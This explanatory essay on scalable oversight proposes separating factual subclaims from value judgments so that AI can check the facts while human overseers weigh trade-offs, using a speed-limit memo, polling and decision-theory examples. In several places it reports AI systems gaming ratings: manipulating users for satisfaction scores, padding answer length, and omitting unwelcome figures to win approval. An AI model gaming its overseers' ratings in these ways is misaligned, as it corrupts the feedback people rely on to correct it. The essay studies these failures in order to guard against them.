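# Splitting value-laden oversight questions into factual claims that AI can check

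## The proposal and the problem it addresses

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems with more knowledge or better reasoning than their own. It matters because developers rely on human judgment to teach a system what a good answer is. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's answers, developers train a second model to predict the ratings, and they then train the system to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The overseer is the person or panel whose judgment developers use to train, grade or approve a system.

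Some questions that overseers face mix facts with values. For example, whether policy advice is good depends on what the policy would do and how much each effect matters. One proposal is to separate out the factual claims in such questions, have AI systems check or contest them, and leave the overseer a smaller question about what matters.

### Why overseers struggle

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether a person can perform them or judge the result. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise a good performance. For a third group of tasks, they cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to spot without help. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei,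 2018) gives economic policy as an example. An overseer could judge a policy by watching the economy for several years, but such a slow training signal is of little use. Developers then tend to use a quick proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system strongly optimised to raise that number may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists four reasons why a person's direct answer to a hard question may be wrong. Quick answers bring out people's cognitive and ethical biases. People also lack specialist knowledge, and may need to know both medicine and law to decide whether an injury amounts to malpractice. Some problems, such as designing the best transit system, take more thought than anyone can give them in the time available. Sometimes the right answer depends on a particular community's customs, which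 an outsider does not know.

Training can build these weaknesses into a system's behavior. In Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024), a podcast interview, Geoffrey Irving recalled an early and fairly harmless case from his time at OpenAI. The raters liked long answers, so the model learned to use its full word limit and then to pick longer words. Once the researchers corrected for length, much of the model's apparent quality disappeared.

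People have trouble judging even claims much simpler than those about economic policy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters with web access to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on average, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers had screened the raters for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, so experts might have done better. But the raters judged only single sentences, and an overseer usually has to judge a whole document.

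### The speed-limit memo

As a running example, suppose a city asks an AI system whether to lower its speed limit, and the system writes a memo recommending the change. An overseer must judge whether the memo is good advice.

This question is value-laden, meaning that its answer depends on what matters and how much, as well as on facts about the world. The verdict is the overseer's overall judgment on it ("this advice is good"). The question contains factual subclaims, which are statements that evidence could settle without anyone deciding what is good or important. Examples are claims about how many deaths the lower limit would prevent and how many hours drivers would lose. These forecasts may be hard, but a person who cares only about safety and a person who cares only about travel time could use the same evidence to settle them. Better traffic data will not settle how many lost hours the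 city should accept for each death prevented. The evaluative remainder is whatever people must still decide, such as this trade-off, once every factual subclaim has an answer.

Suppose the overseer rates the memo as bad advice. She may think it overstates the deaths prevented, or she may accept the estimate but think the memo gives too little weight to people's time. The rating is the same in both cases, so a developer who trains the system on it cannot tell which fault to correct, and the system may learn to produce memos with more agreeable numbers.

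### The argument

Put as an argument, the proposal has four premises:

1. Many contested verdicts rest partly on factual claims.
2. It is possible to separate those claims from the rest of the question.
3. AI systems can check the separated claims reliably.
4. What remains is small enough for people to judge well.

If all four premises hold, an overseer can reach a sound verdict on an answer she could not have produced or assessed on her own. Later sections test each premise.

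If the third premise is false, the overseer bases her decision on the wrong numbers, however carefully she weighs them. If the fourth is false, she has good numbers but they don't help her decide, though she may feel more confident. The word "small" in the fourth premise is also ambiguous. The memo's evaluative remainder is small in that it fits on a single line, but that doesn't make it easy to settle. The argument works only if it is easy, or at least easier than the original question.

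Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute state this condition for a related problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They discuss research judgments that people get systematically wrong, such as how far an experiment on one model bears on the safety of another. They argue that splitting such a judgment into parts is useful as long as people can judge each part more accurately than the whole. They expect experts to still disagree about some parts, and they call it an open question how often the condition holds. The fourth premise is, if anything, harder to establish for value-laden questions, because the speed-limit trade-off may have no single right answer, while their examples have right answers that people miss.

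### Three ways for AI to help

Researchers have proposed several procedures that could check these factual claims. They intended the procedures mostly for hard questions in general, and separating facts from values is one of several uses.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, typically a person, picks the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing", and their method relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises formal proofs that, for some versions of debate, a few human judgments are enough to catch a wrong claim.

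In amplification, an overseer answers a hard question by delegating easier subquestions to AI systems and combining the answers. The developers then train these systems to imitate the combined answer, so the overseer has more capable systems to delegate to in the next round.

AI-assisted evaluation is a looser category. The overseer judges the answer herself, with help from an AI that might list flaws, fetch evidence or go through a rubric (a list of grading criteria). Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that people who could see model-written critiques of a summary identified about 50% more flaws in it.

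All three depend on the help being easier to judge than the answer. Saunders and colleagues compare this to software, where confirming a bug that someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it. This is often plausible for factual subclaims. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from the same year as the debate paper, already questioned whether debate's central assumption holds "outside domains of easily fact-checkable statements". The four-premise argument can be read as a reply to that doubt, because under it AI systems handle only the checkable statements.

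Working examples of this separation exist on a modest scale. *EJAI* (2026), a civic AI project on data centres and environmental justice, includes a prompt that tells a language model to split each sentence of a generated answer into factual claims and "interpretive statements". Only the factual claims count as checkable against a source document. The classification depends heavily on wording, because one rule treats any report of what somebody says, even a hedged one, as a factual claim. Under that rule, "residents say the siting is unfair" would count as factual, and an auditor could confirm it from a transcript without learning whether the siting is unfair.

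Jain and colleagues' fact-checker helps show what "reliably" in the third premise has to include. It divides a sentence into factual claims, searches for evidence on each, quotes what it finds, and then rates the claims and the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the agreement between runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided human raters. It therefore worked better to let the fact-checker rate the sentences it was confident about and pass the others to people. When those people also saw the search results and quoted evidence, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing them the fact-checker's own labels, reasoning and confidence led them to rely on it too much. An overseer who receives a list of subclaims already labelled "true" faces the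 same risk.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

### Alaska or Bali

Irving and Askell illustrate debate with an AI assistant that helps a traveller choose a holiday, an example that happens to involve both facts and preferences. The traveller judges between two debaters, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has no reply, and Bali wins.

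Facts alone decided this line of the debate. The traveller probably did not know how long an expedited passport takes, but could look it up. In another line, the supporter of Alaska objects that Bali is far too hot, and the supporter of Bali replies that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The supporter of Alaska then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer. The supporter of Bali answers that it is January, and Bali wins again. The month is a fact and the liking for heat is a preference, and the conclusion depends on both. A traveller who liked the cold could accept every statement about passports, seasons and temperatures and still sensibly choose Alaska.

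The example suits the proposal better than most policy questions would. "You prefer hot to cold" states a preference, but it is also a fact about the judge, who can confirm it immediately, and nobody else's tastes matter. The overseer of the speed-limit memo cannot settle the trade-off between deaths and hours by consulting her own liking for fast roads, because other people will bear most of the consequences. She could survey residents to learn what they prefer, but she would still have to decide how to weigh a majority's convenience against the safety of the people most likely to be hit by a car.

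The 2018 version of the holiday debate also assumes that the judge can rank any two destinations once the relevant facts are out, which is a simple case of the fourth premise. Irving and colleagues consider how this could fail. A debater might argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, and Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward that admission if the debater can defend it. Such an answer would be odd for holidays, but it could easily be the honest one when the comparison is between deaths and hours.

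### Whether the two parts come apart

Irving and Askell are themselves cautious about the second premise. Much of AI training asks people whether one action or outcome is better than another, and they point out that the answers mix facts and values. If a system's task is to say things, for example, "better" statements could include that rain falls from clouds, that rain is good for plants and that many people dislike rain. They also hold that developers cannot cleanly separate facts from values when building machine-learning models, because values are entangled with many facts about the world. For example, a model can apply a rule that refers to gender only if it recognises gender accurately. They cite a study of commercial gender classifiers that found error rates of 1% for white men and up to 34% for black women. Errors like these would affect whom the rule protected, whatever value it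 expressed.

This is evidence about what a model learns from many blended judgments. It doesn't show whether a person, or an AI system under instruction, can do the more limited task of picking out the claims in one memo that evidence could settle. But it does count against a strong reading of the second premise, on which every question divides cleanly into facts and values. Amplification has the same problem when a person combines the answers to subquestions, a step that Christiano and colleagues say "usually involves both facts and value judgments". In the podcast interview, the host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested that many arguments mix facts, values and inferences, and that people find it hard even to say which is which. Irving agreed, and hoped that a careful procedure could direct most of the overseer's time to the weakest part of an argument.

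### What the proposal does not claim

Asking the AI system for the verdict would be simpler, but it could hide a value judgment. A capable system could read the traffic studies, assume some exchange rate between deaths and hours, and report that the lower limit is right. The exchange rate would then be the system's or its developer's, and readers of the memo might never notice that anyone had chosen one. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on AI in American government agencies, calls this "values laundering" and argues that trade-offs between values need a democratic legitimacy that no technical system can supply, however capable it is. On the most consequential political questions, the article would have AI clarify what is to be decided and let people decide. The four-premise argument divides the work in much the same way. But the article also notes that others have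 accused scientific advice to governments of laundering values behind an appearance of neutrality. The same could happen in the four-premise argument if values have already entered through the supposedly factual list, which makes keeping the verdict in human hands a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

The proposal's first premise is only that moral disagreement is partly factual. Two council members might agree on every number in the memo and still vote on opposite sides, and the argument doesn't imply that either is mistaken. Irving and Askell expect disagreement about which actions are good to persist between individuals and between cultures even after ideal reflection, with all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. When a question depends on such a disagreement, they would have an AI system choose an action that is reasonable on either view or return the question to humans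 for more deliberation. They regard inaction as a fallback that is usually safe, if not always best. It is a less comfortable fallback for the speed limit, because keeping the old limit is also a choice, and some people will die as a result if the memo's estimates are right.

The proposal's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how much of a disagreement is factual. If the council members disagree mainly about how many crashes the lower limit would prevent, good checking could bring them most of the way to agreement. If they differ only over what an hour of other people's time is worth, checking will show them precisely where they disagree but won't resolve it.

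## When a disagreement about values is really about facts

People who disagree about a policy often can't tell whether they are arguing about facts or about values. The philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two council members disagree in belief if one thinks a lower speed limit will prevent four deaths a year and the other thinks it will prevent one. They disagree in attitude if one is for the lower limit and the other is against it.

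Ethical arguments usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, according to Oxford University Press's summary of Stevenson's essay, but attitudes predominate because they determine which beliefs are relevant and when the dispute is over. The council argues about crashes because somebody's support depends on them. Scientific methods can normally settle a disagreement in belief, and this may bring attitudes together, but people who agree on all the facts may still take opposite sides. A council might also vote unanimously even though its members' beliefs and priorities differ, because those differences cancel out.

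Stevenson applied the same analysis to a person deciding alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that he called a moral problem personal when one individual is uncertain, and interpersonal when people disagree. An overseer with the speed-limit memo may have a personal problem of this kind. She may be unsure what the limit would do, or she may know and still feel torn.

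In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that any policy conclusion rests on a prediction about the consequences of doing one thing rather than another. Like Stevenson, he accepted that agreement on the facts might not end a dispute. But he thought that disinterested citizens in the Western world, and especially in the United States, differed over economic policy mainly because they made different predictions, and that progress in economics could in principle remove those differences.

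If Friedman's claim is right and holds beyond economics, good fact-checking could settle a large share of policy disputes. But he offered it only as a judgment about his own time, and he limited it to "disinterested" citizens, which excludes many of the people who argue about policy. A delivery driver and a parent on a busy road, for example, both have a stake in the speed limit. An overseer with no stake in the matter is closer to the citizens he had in mind.

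### The conditional test

One way to tell whether a disagreement is about facts or values is to ask whether the people involved would still disagree if they accepted the same facts. This is the conditional test. If they would still disagree, at least part of the dispute is about values. Otherwise, it is about facts, even if they argued in terms of values.

Suppose a lower speed limit would add 200,000 hours a year to drivers' total travel time. Ana and Ben, two council members, would each accept up to 100,000 lost hours for every death prevented. Ana expects the limit to prevent four deaths a year, which comes to 50,000 hours per death, so she votes for it. Ben expects it to prevent one, which comes to 200,000 hours per death, so he votes against it. If they agreed on the number of deaths prevented, they would vote the same way. Carla, a third member, would accept only 20,000 hours per death,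 so she votes against the limit and would do so on either estimate. Proof that Ana's estimate is right would therefore change Ben's vote but not Carla's.

This test is hard to run on real people. They have to accept the facts, not just hear them. Their verdict may also depend on several facts when the researcher changes only one. Some researchers have approximated the test by asking people to imagine that a fact is different and say whether they would change their minds. Others have corrected a false belief and measured whether the related attitude changed.

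### Asking people to imagine different facts

The death penalty is a convenient subject for the first method because its supporters commonly argue both that executions deter other murderers and that murderers deserve to die. Evidence could settle the first claim, but as Radelet and Akers (1996) point out in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, no empirical research can settle the second.

For *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment* (1983), Ellsworth and Ross surveyed 500 residents of Northern California. Of these, 58.8% supported the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and 10.4% were undecided. The respondents generally knew little about the relevant facts, and they said their attitude would not change if their beliefs about deterrence turned out to be wrong. When asked for their reasons, they tended to endorse every reason on their own side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that the attitude did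 not come from reasoned beliefs and might instead be an emotional expression of ideological self-image.

Radelet and Akers report other figures from the survey that fit this picture. Of the supporters, 82% agreed that the country needs capital punishment to show criminals that "we really mean business", against 3.1% of opponents. Yet 46% of all respondents thought that abolishing the death penalty would have no significant effect on a state's murder rate, and another 32.6% had no idea. Only about a fifth could have thought abolition would make a significant difference, while 58.8% favoured the penalty, so many supporters must have lacked a firm belief in deterrence, at least on that wording.

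National Gallup polls appear to show the opposite. In 1986, 70% of respondents supported the death penalty, and this fell to 51% when Gallup asked them to suppose that new evidence proved it did not deter murder. In 1991, Gallup asked supporters a similar question, and support fell from 76% to 52%. Radelet and Akers take this to mean that belief in deterrence is a major factor in public support.

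The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In the 1991 poll, roughly a third of supporters would have dropped their support. Losing that many would transform the politics of the issue, but Ellsworth and Ross's description still fits the typical supporter, since the other two thirds would not have changed their minds. On this evidence, the proposal's first premise (that many contested verdicts rest partly on factual claims) is true of a large minority of supporters, as far as deterrence is concerned.

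The result also depends on which fact the pollster picks. *Americans More Skeptical of Any Deterrent Effect of Death Penalty* (Death Penalty Information Center, 2004) describes a December 2003 Harris poll that found 69% support for the death penalty. Only 37% would still support it if they believed that courts convicted "quite a substantial number" of innocent people of murder. Support fell further than it did when Gallup asked about deterrence. The comparison is rough because the polls are twelve years apart and worded differently, but a pollster who tested only deterrence would have underestimated how much the facts mattered.

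In 1991 Gallup also found that support for the death penalty would drop from 76% to 53% if life imprisonment without parole were available as an alternative. Radelet and Akers note that respondents often wrongly believe that a murderer who escapes execution will be released after a short sentence. Some of the drop may therefore come from correcting that belief. But the question also gives people another punishment to choose, so it is a less precise version of the conditional test.

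All these answers are predictions that people make about themselves, and people may predict badly. Americans' beliefs about deterrence later changed a great deal. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Gallup Poll Results*, 61% thought the death penalty was an effective deterrent in 1986, while 62% thought it was not in 2004. Gallup still found more than two in three Americans in favour of the death penalty in the early 2000s, close to the 70% of 1986, even though many supporters had said that their belief in deterrence was important to them. However, the polls did not follow the same individuals, and other things were clearly affecting support, which had risen as high as 80% in between.

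Opinion that looks stable on a yes-or-no question can shift when people are given a realistic alternative. When Gallup asked people to choose between the death penalty and life without parole, the share preferring life without parole rose from 32% in 1994 to 46% in 2004.

### Correcting a belief and measuring the attitude

Experiments avoid the problem of self-prediction because the researcher changes the belief. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments run during the 2016 American presidential campaign, when supporters had strong reasons to resist unwelcome facts.

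The first used Donald Trump's convention speech, which suggested that crime was rising sharply. The researchers recruited 1,203 people through the polling firm Morning Consult and 2,983 through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each person to read one of five articles. One was about birdwatching, and another reported Trump's claims without correction. The other three added official figures showing a long fall in violent crime. One of those three also included a denial by Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, and another included both his denial and his suggestion that the FBI could not be trusted.

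The fact-check made Trump supporters in the Morning Consult sample perceive a smaller rise in crime. On a five-point scale where higher numbers meant a greater perceived rise, they averaged 4.17 after the uncorrected article and 3.31 after the fact-check. The average was 3.62 with Manafort's denial added and 3.65 with the attack on the FBI, so even a rebuttal from their own side did not cancel the effect. But the fact-check had no significant effect on how favourably they viewed Trump.

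The second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate. Trump had said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. A random half of the participants then read that, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment had fallen in both states and each had gained 70,000 jobs in a year. Trump supporters who read this gave more accurate answers about unemployment than those who did not, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Five days later they were somewhat less likely to say Trump had won the debate. Their opinion of him and intention to vote for him had not measurably changed.

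Coppock et al. (2023) also summarise the research as showing that fact-checks reliably make beliefs more accurate, but that their effects on attitudes to the politician are "minuscule at best".

This is strong evidence that a person can accept a correction and keep the attitude it seemed to threaten. It is weaker as a version of the conditional test, because a vote for a president depends on many things besides one statistic about crime. A supporter who cared mostly about taxes or judges had no reason to switch. An overseer judging the speed-limit memo makes a much narrower decision, and the number of deaths prevented is central to it. A better analogue would have corrected beliefs about crime and then measured support for a policy, such as longer prison sentences.

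The other weakness is that the two camps never came to accept the same facts. In the researchers' regression estimates, Clinton supporters averaged about 3.3 after the uncorrected article and 2.7 after the fact-check. Both groups moved in the same direction, but Trump supporters still thought crime had risen more than Clinton supporters did, by about 0.6 points. So the experiment shows what happens when people become better informed, but it can't show whether they would still disagree if they were equally well informed.

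### Why an attitude might stay put

Suppose an overseer rates the memo as bad advice and says it exaggerates the deaths prevented. An AI system checks the estimate and she accepts that it is sound, but she still rates the memo as bad advice. One explanation is that the estimate was never the reason for her rating. She may have disliked the policy, perhaps because she objects to the city telling people how to drive, and criticised the estimate because that seemed a respectable objection. Ellsworth and Ross's respondents, who endorsed every argument on their side, may have been doing something similar.

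People's reasons for opposing the death penalty can differ widely from the arguments made in public. When Pew Research Center asked 638 opponents in November 2011 to explain their view in their own words, only 3% mentioned that the penalty does not deter, down from 7% in a 1991 Gallup survey. Proof that executions deter murder would therefore have refuted a reason that few opponents gave. Over the same period, the share who mentioned flaws in the justice system or the risk of executing the wrong person rose from 11% to 27%. That concern also rests largely on facts, but they are different from the facts in the deterrence debate.

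The other explanation is that the estimate was a real reason for her view, and when it failed she replaced it with another factual claim, for example that the lower limit would slow ambulances. If an AI system then checks that claim, she may move on to one about shop closures.

Nyhan and colleagues looked for a version of this, expecting that Trump supporters who accepted that crime had fallen might explain the fall in a way that suited their politics, for instance by crediting tougher policing and longer sentences. They found no evidence of it. Supporters who read the fact-check accepted the figure but rated the article as less accurate and less fair, and in the Morning Consult sample they also trusted federal crime statistics less. The researchers did not ask them for new reasons to support Trump, so they may still have replaced one reason with another.

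The two explanations call for different responses. If the estimate was never her reason, checking it further won't help, and it would be better to ask what she really objects to. If she is replacing one fact with another, checking the whole set of relevant claims might eventually leave her with nothing factual to dispute. A single correction followed by a single rating isn't enough to show which explanation is right. It would help to ask for her reasons before and after the check and see whether she gives any new ones.

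### Values that shape which facts people accept

The proposal assumes that the overseer first learns the facts and then applies her values. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues argue that on divisive subjects, people's values often influence what they believe the facts are. The Cultural Cognition Project, a group that studies how values affect people's perception of risk, defines cultural cognition as the tendency to fit one's beliefs about disputed facts to the values that define one's cultural identity.

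*Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* reports that people's beliefs on factual questions such as whether executions deter murder and whether global warming is a serious threat are highly correlated and divide along social lines, even though the questions have no bearing on each other. The paper's explanation is that people form factual beliefs that support their outlook, which may be hierarchical or egalitarian, and individualistic or communitarian. On this account, people's values affect what they believe a policy's consequences are, which is different from caring more about their values than about the consequences.

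This creates a problem for the conditional test. An overseer who dislikes restrictions on drivers might sincerely say that she would support the lower limit if it saved lives, which would make her disagreement look entirely factual. But if her dislike also leads her to doubt every study that finds lives saved, she will never accept that the condition is met. AI debate could improve factual accuracy in experiments with neutral questions and still fail to change her mind on this question.

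Kahan's group claims in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* that disputes over issues such as gun control and deterrence can be expected to continue even after researchers have conclusively established the truth. The group's *Modeling Facts, Culture, and Cognition in the Gun Debate* argues that data will change people's minds about gun policy only after they come to see the policy as compatible with their cultural commitments. It supports this partly with computer simulations in which beliefs stay polarised despite compelling evidence. These simulations can show what would follow if people reasoned as the theory describes, but surveys and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

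Critics have replied that the survey evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. *Fact-free gun policy?*, a response to earlier work by Kahan and Donald Braman, accepts that people sometimes dismiss evidence that conflicts with their values. But it points out that the variables in Kahan and Braman's analysis explained only 8% of the variation in attitudes to gun control, and asks why facts should be irrelevant to the other 92%. This is a fair objection to the claim that culture determines attitudes to gun control, but it doesn't show that facts account for the rest, since unexplained variation can also come from other values, personal experience or careless survey answers.

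Nyhan and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they measured how people responded to unwelcome facts. Trump supporters started with a more alarming view of crime, as cultural cognition would predict. Yet the fact-check changed their beliefs at least as much as it changed those of Clinton supporters. In the Morning Consult sample, the shifts relative to the uncorrected article were 0.86 points for Trump supporters and 0.61 for Clinton supporters. There was some sign that the two groups accepted the fact-check unequally when Manafort's rebuttal was included. Nyhan and colleagues also cite a study of 52 issues by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter in which no correction backfired, although the size of the response varied with ideology on about 80% of the issues.

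Values therefore seem to affect people's initial factual beliefs and how much they revise them more than whether they can revise them at all. This makes the proposal more promising than the strongest statements of cultural cognition would suggest. An overseer can still be asked to consider facts first and values second, but her values can influence whether she accepts a factual subclaim. Trump supporters' distrust of federal statistics suggests that an AI checker could gradually lose an overseer's trust by repeatedly reporting unwelcome findings, even if it persuades her on each point.

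### What a small average can hide

An average effect close to zero is compatible with large changes in some people or on some questions. If one supporter in twenty lowered a candidate's rating by two points on a five-point scale and the rest didn't change theirs, the average would fall by only 0.1, which is the fall Nyhan and colleagues estimated for Trump supporters in the Morning Consult sample. The standard error of their estimate was 0.14, so the data could not rule out a true fall of more than a third of a point. "No measurable effect" is therefore a weaker finding than "no effect", though none of this shows that some supporters did change their minds.

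The variation between questions is better documented. In studies using the same broad method, support for the death penalty fell 24 points when respondents imagined a fact about deterrence and 32 points when they imagined one about innocent people. Nyhan and colleagues tested one misstatement at a time, and they acknowledge that correcting a series might have had a larger effect.

A verdict can also depend on a factual estimate without changing every time the estimate is corrected. Ana supports the lower limit because she expects it to prevent four deaths. If an AI system persuades her that the true figure is three, the hours lost per death prevented rise from 50,000 to about 67,000, which she still accepts, so her vote stays the same. An experimenter who saw only her vote might conclude that the number of deaths didn't affect it, although she would have changed sides if the figure had been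 one.

Before any checking begins, an overseer can state which estimate would reverse her verdict. For Ana, it would be any estimate below two deaths a year. AI systems could then focus on whether the true figure is above or below two, and she could ignore an argument over whether it is three or four. Carla would support the limit only if it prevented at least ten deaths, so for her the systems would need to check whether the figure reaches ten. If another member said that no number would change her vote, checking the estimate would not help her decide. Like the answers Gallup collected, these are people's predictions about themselves, and some will prove wrong when the real estimate arrives.

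## Separating what people believe from what they weigh

Decision theory has a standard way to keep beliefs and values apart. To score an option, list its possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each by a number for how good or bad it would be, and add up the results:

score = probability of outcome 1 × weight of outcome 1 + probability of outcome 2 × weight of outcome 2 + …

The option with the highest score is chosen. The probabilities express what a person believes, and the weights (economists call them utilities) express what they care about and how much. Under the proposal, AI systems would supply the probabilities and people would supply the weights. This is the cleanest form of the split, because anyone can correct a probability without changing a weight. It assumes that an AI system can report a probability without making value judgments and that people's values can be expressed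 as fixed weights, and both assumptions are open to dispute.

The speed-limit memo needs only a short version of the calculation. If every death prevented counts the same, only the expected number matters, so a limit certain to prevent two deaths a year is as good as one equally likely to prevent one or three. The expected number is multiplied by the hours a life is worth, and the result is compared with the hours drivers would lose.

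In a new example with invented numbers, the limit adds 400,000 hours a year to drivers' travel time. Ana expects it to prevent four deaths and now values a life at 150,000 hours. Dev, another council member, expects it to prevent one death and values a life at 500,000 hours. Both value the lives saved above the hours lost, so both approve. AI systems then check the two estimates and find that the limit would prevent two deaths, and both members accept this.

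| | Own estimate of deaths prevented | Hours per life | Benefit on own estimate | Benefit at two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 150,000 | 600,000 (approves) | 300,000 (rejects) |
| Dev | 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 (approves) | 1,000,000 (approves) |

Settling the fact made Ana and Dev disagree. They had different weights all along, but their errors about the number of deaths had led them to the same verdict. Ana's verdict reverses at about 2.7 deaths and Dev's at 0.8, so they disagree whenever the finding falls between those two figures.

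### Agreement for incompatible reasons

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gave the name "spurious unanimity" to cases where people prefer the same option for different reasons. Mongin wrote the essay in 1997 to criticize the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too.

Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a neighbour that is modernising fast. One group in the poor country wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to bring in enough people and products to end it. Everyone else treasures the old way of life and expects only a little more convenience. So the whole country wants the bridge, and an international organisation has offered to pay for it. Mongin argues that the organisation should not use this unanimity to justify building the bridge. It needs a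 reason to prefer the bridge, a bare preference is not a reason, and the people's own reasons conflict. He concludes only that the agreement gives no support to building the bridge, not that the bridge is a bad idea.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives another example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each gives a weight of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man who thinks his chance of winning is p should fight if p − 5(1 − p) is above zero, which means p must exceed five sixths, or about 83%. Each man puts his own chance at 85% or more, so they can't both be right. If they had similar beliefs about who would win, there would be no duel.

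Whoever wins the duel, one man scores 1 and the other −5, so the average is −2, which is worse than the 0 for no duel. Gilboa and colleagues credit the decision theorist Howard Raiffa with noticing in 1968 that every expert on a panel can prefer one option even when the panel's average probabilities and average weights favour another.

The two papers also give a formal reason to handle beliefs and weights separately when a group has to decide. Suppose that society, like each of its members, chooses by the probability-times-weight sum. Mongin reports a theorem that, under some technical conditions, society can't also respect every unanimous preference. Depending on the version of the Pareto principle, either one member's probabilities or weights prevail over everyone else's, or the requirements contradict each other. Gilboa and colleagues avoid this result by requiring society to follow its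 members only when all of them are indifferent between two options and agree on the probabilities involved. Society's weights must then be a weighted sum of the members' weights, and its probabilities a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

Combining people's probabilities in this way does not check whether they are right. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. A third person then asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who has drawn a white ball will guess that the other person drew a black one, and so will answer "odd". If both answer "odd", both must have drawn white, so the total is two, which is even. Any average of their beliefs still favours "odd". *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the related objection that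 Gilboa and colleagues' condition can commit society to a preference that every member would give up after pooling their private information. An AI checker should therefore collect the evidence behind the overseers' estimates, because averaging them could repeat the mistake in the urn example.

Ana and Dev are less at odds than the duellists, since both want fewer deaths and fewer lost hours. But they rank one outcome differently. Ana thinks that preventing two deaths and losing 400,000 hours is worse than no change, and Dev thinks it is better. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test that separates the two cases. The argument is that beliefs can be wrong but tastes can't, so unanimity should count only if some single shared belief would lead everyone to the same preference. The duellists fail, because no shared belief gives both of them better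 than a five-sixths chance. Ana and Dev pass, because both would approve if both expected four deaths to be prevented, even though four is the wrong number. The test can rule out an agreement that no set of facts would justify, but someone still has to find out the facts.

Two approvals from a panel can look like a more reliable training signal than they are. Ana and Dev would both approve a memo with only the claim that the limit "will save lives", because Ana could assume it would save four and Dev could assume one. Ana would not approve a memo with the correct figure. A system that developers train on the panel's verdicts could therefore learn to leave the number out. Asking the panel for estimates as well as verdicts would at least reveal that Ana and Dev assume different numbers.

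### The break-even weight

Once Ana and Dev accept that the limit prevents two deaths, arithmetic can narrow the question that remains. The limit takes 400,000 hours of drivers' time, or 200,000 hours for each death prevented, so the council has to decide whether preventing one death is worth more than that. Neither member has to put an exact value on a life. Ana only has to say that she values it at less than 200,000 hours, and Dev that he values it at more.

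This is the same calculation as asking an overseer which estimate would reverse her verdict, but solved for the other unknown. It is also easier to picture. Two hundred thousand hours is nearly 23 continuous years, although drivers would experience it as a minute here and there.

The break-even weight also shows who needs better evidence. Suppose the AI systems can only narrow the expected number of deaths prevented to between 1.5 and 3. The break-even weight is then between about 133,000 and 267,000 hours. Dev's weight of 500,000 is above that range, so he can vote now. Ana's 150,000 falls inside it, so she has to wait for a better estimate or accept some risk of voting the wrong way by her own standards.

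The question is this simple only when a single weight is undecided. Suppose the limit also prevents 30 serious injuries a year, and Ana counts each as 5,000 hours. The injuries add 150,000 hours of benefit, and the break-even weight for a life drops to 125,000 hours, so Ana now approves. But a member who is unsure about both weights can't decide with one comparison, because a higher weight on injuries can make up for a lower weight on deaths. With three or four undecided weights, few people could work out the trade-offs in their heads. They would have to state their weights and have the total calculated for them.

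### Police bullets in Denver

The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman tried this on a real dispute and published the results in 1976. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes the dispute. In 1974 the Denver police decided to change their handgun ammunition, arguing that conventional round-nosed bullets did too little to stop a person from shooting back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, saying that it flattened on impact and so would stop people more effectively, penetrate less and be less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. The dispute led to a draft law, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (Denver Public Library,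 1974).

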